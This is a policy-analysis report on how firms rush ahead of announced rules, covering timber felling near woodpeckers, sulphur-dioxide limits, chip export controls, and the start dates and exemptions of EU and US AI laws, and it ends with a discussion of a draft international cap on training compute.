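Lueck and Michael measured a rush that had no deadline. Protecting a single colony of red-cockaded woodpeckers could cost the North Carolina landowners they studied between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber. The study follows 1,199 privately owned forest plots that government surveyors visited in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Between the two visits, owners felled the trees on about a third of the plots.

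Lueck and Michael compared plots with many woodpecker colonies nearby to plots with few or none, allowing for the age, species and value of the trees, the quality of the site and the type of owner. The chance that 50-year-old pines were felled during the period was 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171, a number typical of the area where the birds were most common. Going from seven colonies to 171 also lowered the average age of felling by about three years. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners made large changes than that everyone felled slightly early. The average would also fall by three years if a tenth of owners cut their pines at 40 years instead of 70.

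Lueck and Michael estimate that owners felled between 5,000 and 15,000 extra acres of mature pine, which could have supported 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies under ideal conditions. By comparison, only 84 colonies lived on private land in the Sandhills, the region with the most woodpeckers, in the early 1980s. The Act also stopped owners from felling trees where woodpeckers already lived, but Lueck and Michael could not measure how much habitat this saved.

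The main weakness is that plots near many colonies were concentrated in the Sandhills, where other factors, such as demand for building land, could have encouraged felling. The estimates for colonies within five miles are also too imprecise to distinguish from zero, although owners that close should have been the most worried. Some of them may already have been under restrictions that prevented felling, which would hide part of the rush.

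The incentive has probably weakened since then. In 1995 the government began promising owners who protected their existing woodpeckers that it would not impose new restrictions if more arrived. Taylor (2026), in *Pit Bull or Paper Tiger?*, attributes the Act's declining power on private land partly to a lack of enforcement and to the difficulty of proving that a change to habitat harmed a protected animal. An owner who does not expect enforcement has little reason to fell trees early.

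A more definite warning can produce a much faster response. Lueck and Michael cite a March 1999 newspaper report that, after North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months as they normally did in a year. The report does not separate projects that were moved earlier from projects that would not otherwise have happened, but the increase is too large to be ordinary variation.

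### The Acid Rain Program and the coal that power plants did not burn

On 15 November 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed a law limiting sulphur dioxide from US power plants. The Acid Rain Program it created began in January 1995 for the oldest and dirtiest plants and in 2000 for the rest. Each plant needed an allowance for every ton it emitted, and owners could trade allowances or save them for later years.

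The economist Hans-Werner Sinn has argued that announcing such a limit can increase pollution before the limit starts, which he calls the green paradox. Mine owners who expect to sell less coal later have a reason to sell more now, which lowers the price, so power plants burn more. The owners of mines with high-sulphur coal have the most to lose, so their coal should become especially cheap. Di Maria and colleagues tested this with monthly records of coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994. They compared plants due to come under the programme in 1995 with plants in the same states that already faced federal limits, to see whether the first group burned more or dirtier coal.

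They found lower prices but no general increase in coal use. On the spot market, where plants buy coal outside their long-term contracts, the price was about 9% lower in 1990–92 than in the three years before, and the discount for high-sulphur coal grew by about 40%. The plants covered from 1995 did not buy more coal overall than the comparison group. Those that bought over 40% of their coal on the spot market increased their purchases by roughly 14–17% relative to other covered plants. But covered plants also moved to cleaner coal. From 1991, the sulphur content of their spot purchases was around 5–7% lower than if they had followed the comparison group.

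The price result is the least secure, because the study had no unaffected coal market for comparison. Even after adjustment for fuel quality and transport costs, prices varied a good deal from year to year, and leaving out 1988, when they were unusually high, would shrink the estimated fall by about two-fifths. Cheaper coal might also have led both groups of plants to burn more. The coal-use result would not capture that increase, although Di Maria and colleagues found no break in the comparison group's use after the announcement.

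They give several reasons why emissions did not rise. Most of the plants already ran close to full capacity, and expanding an ageing plant for four years of cheap coal would have made little sense. Long-term contracts covered 80–90% of coal purchases. State regulators controlled electricity prices, and some required owners to submit plans for complying with the programme. Plants in those states cut the sulphur content of their spot purchases the most, as owners used the lead time to prepare.

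Two other features probably helped prevent a rush. A power company could not burn extra coal in 1994 and store the electricity to sell in 1996, so any gain from hurrying would not have lasted. Regulators also based each plant's allowances on its fuel use in 1985–87, before the government proposed the programme in 1989. Burning more coal after the announcement could not earn a plant a larger share, just as exploding a bomb in 1969 could not make a country a recognised nuclear-weapon state.

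### Where the rushes were large, small or absent

| Case | Measured response | Time to act |
|---|---|---|
| Wetlands, 1999 | 15 to 20 times the usual yearly development | A few months |
| Trucks, 2007 standards | Sales up about 31% for seven months | About six years |
| Trucks, 2002 standards | Production up 20–23% for six months | Shortened by the EPA |
| Pines near woodpeckers, 1984–90 | Chance of felling up from 44% to 51% | No fixed date |
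| Coal plants, 1990–94 | No overall increase in coal use | About four years |

The largest response came where people could act quickly and keep the benefit. A landowner can dig a drainage ditch in days, and the land stays drained. A truck also keeps its value after the deadline, but factories can build only a limited number each year. Coal plants had little spare capacity and no benefit to carry past the deadline. A longer lead time did not by itself produce a bigger rush. Truck buyers had about six years' notice but still seem to have bought mainly near the end of that period.

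Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest that the 2007 truck standards stood out because they were the most expensive to comply with and required technology that buyers did not trust, while the other standards mostly relied on equipment already available. They expected no rush before the 2019–2027 fuel-efficiency standards because fuel savings would more than cover the higher price of the trucks.

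The woodpecker case is in between. Felling was easy and the money from the timber lasted, but most owners could not be sure a woodpecker would ever arrive. Many also valued old pines for hunting or for their beauty, and the timber money could not replace what they would have lost by felling early.

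## Buying AI chips before export controls took effect

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. The supply of these chips limits training, because a developer cannot use more compute than its chips can provide in the time available.

Buying chips before export controls take effect is the closest thing so far to a rush for training compute. It is harder to measure than the rush to buy trucks because most of the evidence comes from company filings and anonymous sources.

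### Almost no notice in 2022

The Commerce Department released the first controls on 7 October 2022, and the main parts applied within two weeks. Some companies asked for longer notice in future. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the department that writes export rules, agreed that more time would reduce confusion and help firms comply. But it argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking machines and stockpile parts for future supercomputers. Unlike the long lead time that American officials wanted in 1974 for their own laboratories to use, a delay in 2022 would have helped the buyers the rule was aimed at.

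The short notice left little time for a last-minute rush, but the threshold had a gap. It covered only chips that combined high processing power with very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, slowed the connections and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800. Business Today (2023) reports that the company created both for the Chinese market to comply with the rules. In the decision rule, A was close to V, so Chinese developers lost fairly little when they could no longer buy the originals. They also had almost a year to buy the new versions before the government closed the loophole, as Hetzner (2023) put it in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*.

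### Thirty days' notice that became six

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau announced new thresholds that covered the A800 and H800 and would take effect a month later. In a filing that day, Nvidia (2023) told investors that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results, because demand was strong worldwide.

On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the controls applied immediately to its more powerful data-centre chips, which cut the lead time for those chips to six days. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) lists the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S, and notes that the Bureau had given Nvidia a similar early order before. According to TechNode (2023), Chinese customers such as Tencent and ByteDance could no longer get AI products from Nvidia. The RTX 4090, a gaming card that the new rule also covered, was not on the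 list, so it apparently kept the November date.

There is good evidence that Nvidia tried to beat the deadline. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had completed its 2023 orders and was pushing to deliver some 2024 orders before the rule took effect. Those orders already had later delivery dates, so Nvidia was moving deliveries forward rather than responding to ordinary growth in demand.

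The amount that arrived early is much less certain. The same report put the Chinese orders that Nvidia might have to cancel at $5 billion, but Nvidia probably delivered only a small part of that in six days. It could not make many more chips at such short notice, so early deliveries to China would have had to come from existing stock or from other customers' orders. It also had less reason to hurry than its Chinese customers did, since it could sell the same chips elsewhere.

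Cutting the notice period short probably stopped most of this rush, but buyers learn from it not to trust an announced date. The next time a government gives thirty days' notice, they have reason to order in the first week.

### Stockpiling memory in 2024

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and supplies it with data very quickly. In August 2024 three anonymous sources told Reuters that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling this memory from Samsung because they expected American restrictions. The companies had been buying more since early that year, according to the Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah, *Chinese firms stock high-end Samsung chips amid pending US curbs* (2024). One source said China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from high-bandwidth memory in the first half of 2024.

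The Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* on 2 December 2024, and the rule's memory controls applied from 31 December. Buyers had 29 days' formal notice, but some had started stocking up most of a year before the deadline.

Part of the 30% was ordinary demand. Nori Chiou, an investment director quoted in the Reuters report, said China's demand for Samsung's memory was exceptionally high because American orders had filled other manufacturers' capacity. Micron, one of Samsung's two rivals, had stopped selling this memory to China the year before, and the other, SK Hynix, had sold out for 2024. Chinese buyers would have needed Samsung even if nobody had expected new controls. Huawei was also putting the memory straight into its Ascend AI chips.

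A share of revenue does not show how much memory was stockpiled, and Reuters' sources said the volume and value of the stockpile were hard to estimate. A better measure would be the amount of memory that Chinese companies bought minus the amount their factories put into finished chips over the same months. Without a register of who holds what, outsiders would have to estimate both numbers.

The evidence that companies stockpiled is fairly convincing, since several firms were involved and the buying had an obvious motive. Most of the demand was for a type of memory two generations behind the best, which suggests that buyers bought whatever was available.

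### Four months' notice for a rule that never applied

The AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, had the longest lead time. The Bureau published it on 13 January 2025 but did not require compliance until 15 May, according to JD Supra. In May the Bureau announced it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

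Four months is long enough to bring forward a large order, and buyers in countries that would have needed licences for the first time had a reason to do so, but it is unclear whether many did. High chip sales that spring would not be strong evidence of a rush, because data-centre builders were already buying nearly everything Nvidia could supply. Some buyers may also have doubted that the rule would survive, since the Biden administration issued it a week before leaving office. The best test would be to compare orders from countries facing strict and loose limits, before and after January.

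Another control that spring, on Nvidia's H20 chip, had no lead time. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with the 2023 thresholds. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that Nvidia could not deliver about $2.5 billion worth of H20 chips that quarter and expected to lose up to $8 billion in the next. With a few weeks' notice, Nvidia could presumably have delivered many of those chips.

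### How long the chips stayed useful

In December 2024, fourteen months after Nvidia had to stop selling H800 chips to China, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them in about two months. DeepSeek did not say whether it had bought the chips early because of the controls, but the chips were clearly still useful.

A stockpile loses value mainly because rivals' training runs keep growing. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, chips that can match the largest run today could supply only a fifth of the compute for the largest run a year from now, and a twenty-fifth in two years, assuming the runs take equally long. DeepSeek's run used roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4 the following year. Developers can partly make up for having less compute by using better methods, and older chips can still train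 smaller models or run finished ones.

By 2026 stockpiles were probably no longer the main source of compute for the best Chinese models. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese model showed signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, a newer generation that the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, said this training might have taken place in data centres abroad. This is a single news report that does not name the models, but it fits with how quickly the older chips fell behind.

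### Renewed sales that Beijing held back

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The rule, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of each product to China at half the quantity shipped to US customers. Like the quota on large nuclear tests that some senators wanted in 1974, this cap limits how much activity anyone can bring forward before a later limit takes effect.

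Chinese companies had good reason to buy quickly, because the US government had already tightened its rules several times and could do so again. According to Fudan University, by May it had approved about ten of them to buy up to 75,000 chips each. But AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that in July a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal".

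The Chinese government was holding back purchases of H200s. It wanted to build demand for domestic chips, which made up more than 41% of shipments in China in 2025, and it distrusted a condition that the H200s pass through the United States for testing. In August it let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under its own import licences. James (2026) adds in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

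Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The timing of the sales depended heavily on when Beijing issued its licences, so the jump just before the halt may not have been a rush to buy. The sales show that chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 banned in 2022, were still worth buying four years later.

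### Ninety days of rented compute

A company can also train a model on chips it rents in another country. On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' computing power. That is a little over a third of the computing power of the chips DeepSeek used to train V3, based on Nvidia's specifications.

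The rule took effect three days after the Bureau filed it for public inspection, but data centres that were already serving Chinese customers at that scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they may lose access to future exports. Ninety days is long enough for a training run like DeepSeek's, so a Chinese developer that already rented enough chips could start one last large run after the announcement and finish it in time. The allowance covers only services that began before publication, so new customers cannot do this.

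Data-centre owners may not want to help with a last run. The Bureau says some earlier arrangements of this kind were already unlawful, though Morrison Foerster thinks its legal claims could be contested. The owners also depend on American chips for their next expansion. Technopolis News cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year.

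### Buying on rumours

| Control | Official notice | Evidence of early buying | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2022 | Up to two weeks | No reliable figure | Unknown |
| Chips, 2023 | 31 days, cut to 6 for some | Nvidia tried to deliver 2024 orders early; $5 billion at stake | Good on the attempt, poor on the amount |
| Memory, 2024 | 29 days | China about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory | Fair on the stockpiling, poor on the amount |
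| Diffusion rule, 2025 | Four months | No reliable figure | Unknown |
| Rented compute, 2026 | 3 days, or 90 for existing services | Too early to measure | Unknown |

The memory case shows that official notice can understate how much warning buyers had. Chinese companies were already buying more memory in early 2024, months before Reuters reported in late July that a package of controls would cover it, and almost a year before the government published the package. The earlier controls on chips made controls on memory a reasonable guess, even without a date or details, and holding unused memory costs mainly interest and some loss of value as better types appear. The buying also fits List and colleagues' model, which predicts steady purchases over many months when a limit could arrive at any time.

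Leaks are hard to avoid because so many people help prepare these rules. The Bureau consults industry committees, and in 2024 the government spent months trying to persuade Japan and the Netherlands to adopt their own restrictions. A few days before the December rule, Fortune (2024) described its memory provisions and named the manufacturers they would affect. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported the 2026 rule before the Bureau released it. Less consultation would mean fewer leaks but more mistakes like those the Bureau had to correct after 2022.

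Legislation gives even more warning. In December 2025 Representative Brian Mast introduced a bill requiring the government to notify Congress before chips at least as powerful as the H20 go to adversaries (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026). In April the committee also approved the MATCH Act, which would further limit China's access to chipmaking machines (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). Many bills that pass a committee never become law, so p is lower than for a finished rule. But a Chinese chipmaker can order machines while Congress is still debating the bill.

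## Start dates and exemptions in existing AI laws

The AI laws that use training compute do not stop anyone from training a large model, although export controls can deprive a developer of chips. The European Union, California and New York have set compute thresholds above which developers have duties, as did a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

This makes hurrying much less valuable. In the decision rule, V − A shrinks to the cost of the duties, including any loss from revealing things the developer would rather keep secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying costs €10 million for one model. Releasing the model a month early would avoid that cost but cut short its testing, adding a 5% chance of a fault that costs €500 million. H is then €25 million, which is more than the €10 million saved, so the developer does better to wait. Under a cap, a developer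 that waited would lose the difference in value between the model it wanted to train and the best one it could still lawfully train, which might be billions of euros.

### The AI Act's dates for general-purpose models

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

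A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act's threshold for systemic risk, must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The developer can dispute the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. But its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and it cannot avoid them by citing its safeguards.

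Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance with the EU AI Act. Even then, the Commission does not expect them to retrain an old model where that is impossible, or to recover information about its training data where doing so would be a disproportionate burden.

The Commission could not enforce any of these duties until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, test models, order a developer to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) described the change as the end of the grace period. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from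 the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the rules faced a first enforcement test over incidents at AI labs, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

### Runs under way and old models that keep improving

A developer still training a model on 2 August 2025 got no exemption, because the cut-off depends on the model's release date. The European Commission expected any company that had trained, was training or was planning a model above 10^25 FLOP for later release to notify it within two weeks of 2 August. Companies that expected difficulties were to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. The Commission promised particular consideration for developers that had never released a model of this size.

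The guidelines are much more lenient towards models that were already on the market. Under them, a model's life starts with its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities. Anything the same developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release, counts as work on the same model. The exemption until August 2027 covers this whole life, so a developer can keep improving an old model without losing the exemption.

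A company that modifies someone else's model faces a stricter test than the original developer. It normally becomes responsible for a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an original trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The original developer could use that much compute, or five times as much, and the result would still count as the same model. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final guidelines make this difference explicit.

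Outside modifiers therefore had a clearer reason to hurry than the large developers did. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that the exemption could help them if both the original and the modified version were on the market before the date. But the Commission thought that few modifications were large enough to pass the one-third test, so probably few companies were in this position.

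Open Future, a European group that campaigns for open access to knowledge, warned in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that developers might present a hypothetical version "4.5" or "3.1" as an update of an older model to extend the grace period. The concern is fair, but the gain is limited because the exemption ends in August 2027 however often the developer updates the model, and a company that wants to compete will eventually need a new pre-training run. The guidelines are also not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act more narrowly.

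### What the Digital Omnibus changed in 2026

A 2026 revision of the Act kept the dates for general-purpose models but changed most of the dates for high-risk systems. High-risk systems are AI products used for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, or as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act classifies them by purpose rather than by training compute.

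The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for these systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended articles, which now give these dates:

| Rule | Applies to new models or systems from | Treatment of older ones |
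|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Had to comply by 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for sensitive purposes | 2 December 2027 | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |

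The 2030 deadline for public authorities' systems did not change.

The postponement moved the exemption's cut-off date as well as the effective date. Under the original Act, a high-risk system had to be on the market before 2 August 2026 to qualify. Now a company selling software that screens job applicants has until 2 December 2027. The Omnibus also makes clear that if the company lawfully sells one copy before that date, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the new requirements.

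This gives companies a strong incentive to get a first copy onto the market, which costs little. But the exemption is less valuable for software than it was for power stations, because a significant design change ends it and software companies revise their products often. Some companies may respond by delaying improvements, much as owners kept old coal plants running.

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old cut-off. A company that had hurried its product out to meet that date had rushed unnecessarily, since it now had another sixteen months. Companies that expect a similar postponement next time will have less reason either to rush a release or to prepare for the rules.

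### American thresholds at 10^26 FLOP

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 set the first US computing threshold that triggered duties for AI developers. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to report planned and current training, their security measures, who held the finished model and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

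The order did not exempt older models, but an exemption would have made little difference because no publicly known model had used 10^26 operations at the time. The 90 days before reporting began were also too short for a company to organise a run of that size. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule turning the reporting duty into regular reports on training planned for the next six months. It never completed the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

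California then adopted the same threshold, 10^26 operations, in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers a developer once it has trained a model above the threshold or has begun training one that it intends to take above it. The total includes compute from the original training run and from later modifications. Every covered developer must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

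SB 53 has no general exemption for older models, but a developer has to publish a report on a model only when it releases a new one or a substantially modified version. A developer that released a model in December 2025 therefore didn't have to publish this report, though it still had to follow the incident rules three weeks later. By rushing a release, a company could avoid at most one report.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and starts on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This prohibition was based on risk rather than compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the Act close to SB 53. The Act gives developers 72 hours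 to report a safety incident. Like SB 53, it regulates the developer as well as each new model, so a company cannot avoid it by releasing a model in December 2026.

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, however much compute they used. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law began to apply on 1 January 2026 but covers systems that developers have made available since January 2022. A company therefore could not avoid the duty by releasing a system in 2025. A disclosure duty can cover past systems more easily than a cap can, because a company can still describe a model it has already trained but cannot undo the training.

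The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and neither had stopped SB 53 when it took effect. The threat still mattered to a developer deciding whether to hurry, because it made the state laws less likely to last.

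### Releases around 2 August 2025

The dates of the best-known releases do not fit a rush to use the exemption for older models. If there had been one, large developers should have released models in July 2025 and then paused releases.

| Model | Developer | Release | Days from the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 24 before |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 5 August 2025 | 3 after |
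| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 5 August 2025 | 3 after |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 5 after |

GPT-5, OpenAI's most important release in two years, is the most telling case. Launching it a week earlier would have given the company until August 2027 to comply. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) lists it among the prominent models released after the duties began, along with Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series. OpenAI may have been unable to finish sooner, but the date had been public for over a year, so a company that badly wanted the exemption would probably have planned for it.

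Grok 4, whose compute is about fifty times the EU threshold, launched before the cut-off. If it reached EU users at launch, xAI has two extra years to comply for that model. There is no sign that xAI chose the launch date to get the extra time, and no developer or official is known to have said that any company brought a release forward to qualify.

The evidence shows no bunching before the date, but four releases are too few to rule out a small effect, and smaller companies may have behaved differently. The modest cost of the duties is one likely reason for the lack of bunching, and there are several others.

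One is that large developers release models every few months. Getting one model exempted would not have spared OpenAI the work of setting up procedures for the next, so the exemption saved less than two years of compliance costs. Another is that the European Commission could not impose fines for the first year. The Commission also promised in its *General FAQ* to assume good faith if developers that had signed its code of practice did not carry out every commitment immediately.

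The rule on updates also reduced the pressure to release before the cut-off. Anthropic presented Claude Opus 4.1 as an upgrade to Opus 4, which it had released in May. If both came from the same pre-training run, the Commission's guidelines treat them as one model, so Anthropic lost nothing by releasing the upgrade three days after the cut-off.

Developers also had little time to work out how much they would gain from an early release. The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July, fifteen days before the duties began. Simmons & Simmons reported that, until shortly before then, governments and EU institutions were discussing whether to postpone the start date.

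Releases were closer together at the end of the year, before SB 53 took effect. Google released Gemini 3 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and Mistral released its 3-series and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. SB 53 probably didn't cause this cluster, though the timing looks more like a rush than anything in the summer. All four companies were releasing models in Europe, where heavier duties already applied, and they had strong commercial reasons to respond quickly to one another's launches.

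### The late rush to publish summaries

The clearest bunching came a year later, in paperwork. Since August 2025, developers had been required to publish summaries of the training data for new models. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reviewed five published summaries, mostly from smaller and open-source developers, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. They found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI, and presumed that companies were taking advantage of the Commission's lack of enforcement powers.

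Many summaries then appeared around the day those powers began. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin counted 39 by 7 August, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). OpenAI's documents show the timing most precisely:

| Model | On the EU market | Date of first summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 |
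| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 29 July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 |

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) came out more than seven months after the model, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) about three months after. Both are dated in the last week before fines became possible. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated the day before that model's release. The company evidently treated the start of enforcement as the real deadline for publishing these summaries.

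The Commission had made it reasonable to comply late. It said in its guidelines that from 2 August 2026 it would fine developers that were not fully compliant on that date. A company that caught up in the last week of July could therefore expect to pay little or nothing for being late. A rush before an AI law may therefore come before the date when penalties start, as well as before the date when the duty does.

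AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a list the lab has continued to update, includes 80 summaries and another 46 models that still lack a summary the lab thinks they should have. The 46 include Claude Opus 4.1 and gpt-oss, though the lab may be too strict about Opus 4.1 if that model counts as an update of Opus 4.

GPT-5 is on neither list, and OpenAI does not explain why. It states that GPT-5.2 is not a modification of an earlier model, but that does not settle how it classifies GPT-5. Early in 2026, the Commission was still assessing whether some newer models had to comply immediately, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. Companies also separate models differently. In August, AIAL found that Google covered whole families in one document, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for related models. Because it is unclear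 what counts as a new model, the share of releases that escaped the duties in 2025 is hard to calculate.

### Release dates and training dates

The AI Act's cut-off for general-purpose models depends on when a model is released, so a developer trying to meet it has to hurry the last stage of its work, when it tests the model for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards. If the cut-off depended on when training ended, the developer would have to hurry the training run instead, but could then test the model for as long as it liked.

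A release can also be very small. The European Commission counts a model as on the market once a customer in the EU can access it through a programming interface, or once the developer copies it onto a customer's computers. In principle, a developer could have supplied an early version to one customer in July 2025 and kept improving it under the exemption. That would have been a token start, like Britain's battle cruiser orders of 1921, but the early version would have had to work well enough for commercial use.

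A company can also avoid a release trigger by launching in the United States and waiting to offer the model in Europe, or by selling access only to customers elsewhere. These options make a rush less necessary. But release would be a poor trigger for a cap on training, because a company that avoided release could still train a model of any size and use it internally.

One duty in the Act does begin with training. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10^25 FLOP. Because companies allocate chips well in advance, under the guidelines they should estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week period starts then, even if release is many months away.

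Under the Commission's rules for that estimate, developers must count the compute they use to generate private training data, including data they later discard. They can leave out failed experiments and the training of a larger model whose answers they use to teach a smaller one, a method called distillation. A company could therefore train a very large model, keep it off the market, and sell a distilled version that stays below 10^25 FLOP. Under a duty threshold, the company would avoid some paperwork. A cap with the same counting rule would still stop the large run, but companies could train large models before the cap took effect and distill smaller ones from them for years.

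## How much AI training could be rushed before a cap

No government has capped training compute, so any estimate of a last-minute rush has to start from draft agreements and the speed of AI chips. With a lead time as long as the one before the 1974 limit on nuclear tests, a developer with 100,000 chips could use more than four times as much compute as it took to train Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate.

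### What two draft agreements exempt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets out a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

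People could keep using any model trained before the agreement, whatever its size. According to Scher and colleagues, there were already 50 to 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. They thought governments could not stop people from using these models, because developers had released many of them for anyone to download. The exemption's cut-off is the day the agreement enters into force, so a developer that finished an enormous run the day before could keep the model.

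The draft is much stricter about improving old models. Any further training of a model from before the agreement counts as post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its main run. Each post-training run may use at most 10^23 FLOP, one five-thousandth of Grok 4's compute. It is unclear from the definition whether several runs on the same model count toward a single limit, but inspectors would have to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP.

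This gives developers a reason to rush post-training as well as the main run. Post-training is also where they do much of the work of making a model refuse dangerous requests. A company that spent the whole lead time on the main run might be left with a very capable model and too little allowance to make it safe, unless the coalition's technical body granted it an exception.

The draft has no special rule for runs under way on the first day. Under the general rule, a government that discovers a run above the cap must report it and halt it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval. But developers save copies of a model throughout training, and a copy from late in a halted run may work nearly as well as the finished model. The draft does not settle whether a half-trained model counts as one created before the agreement. If it does, a developer who misses the deadline by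 a few weeks loses little, whereas designers would have learned almost nothing from a bomb still in its shaft on 31 March 1976.

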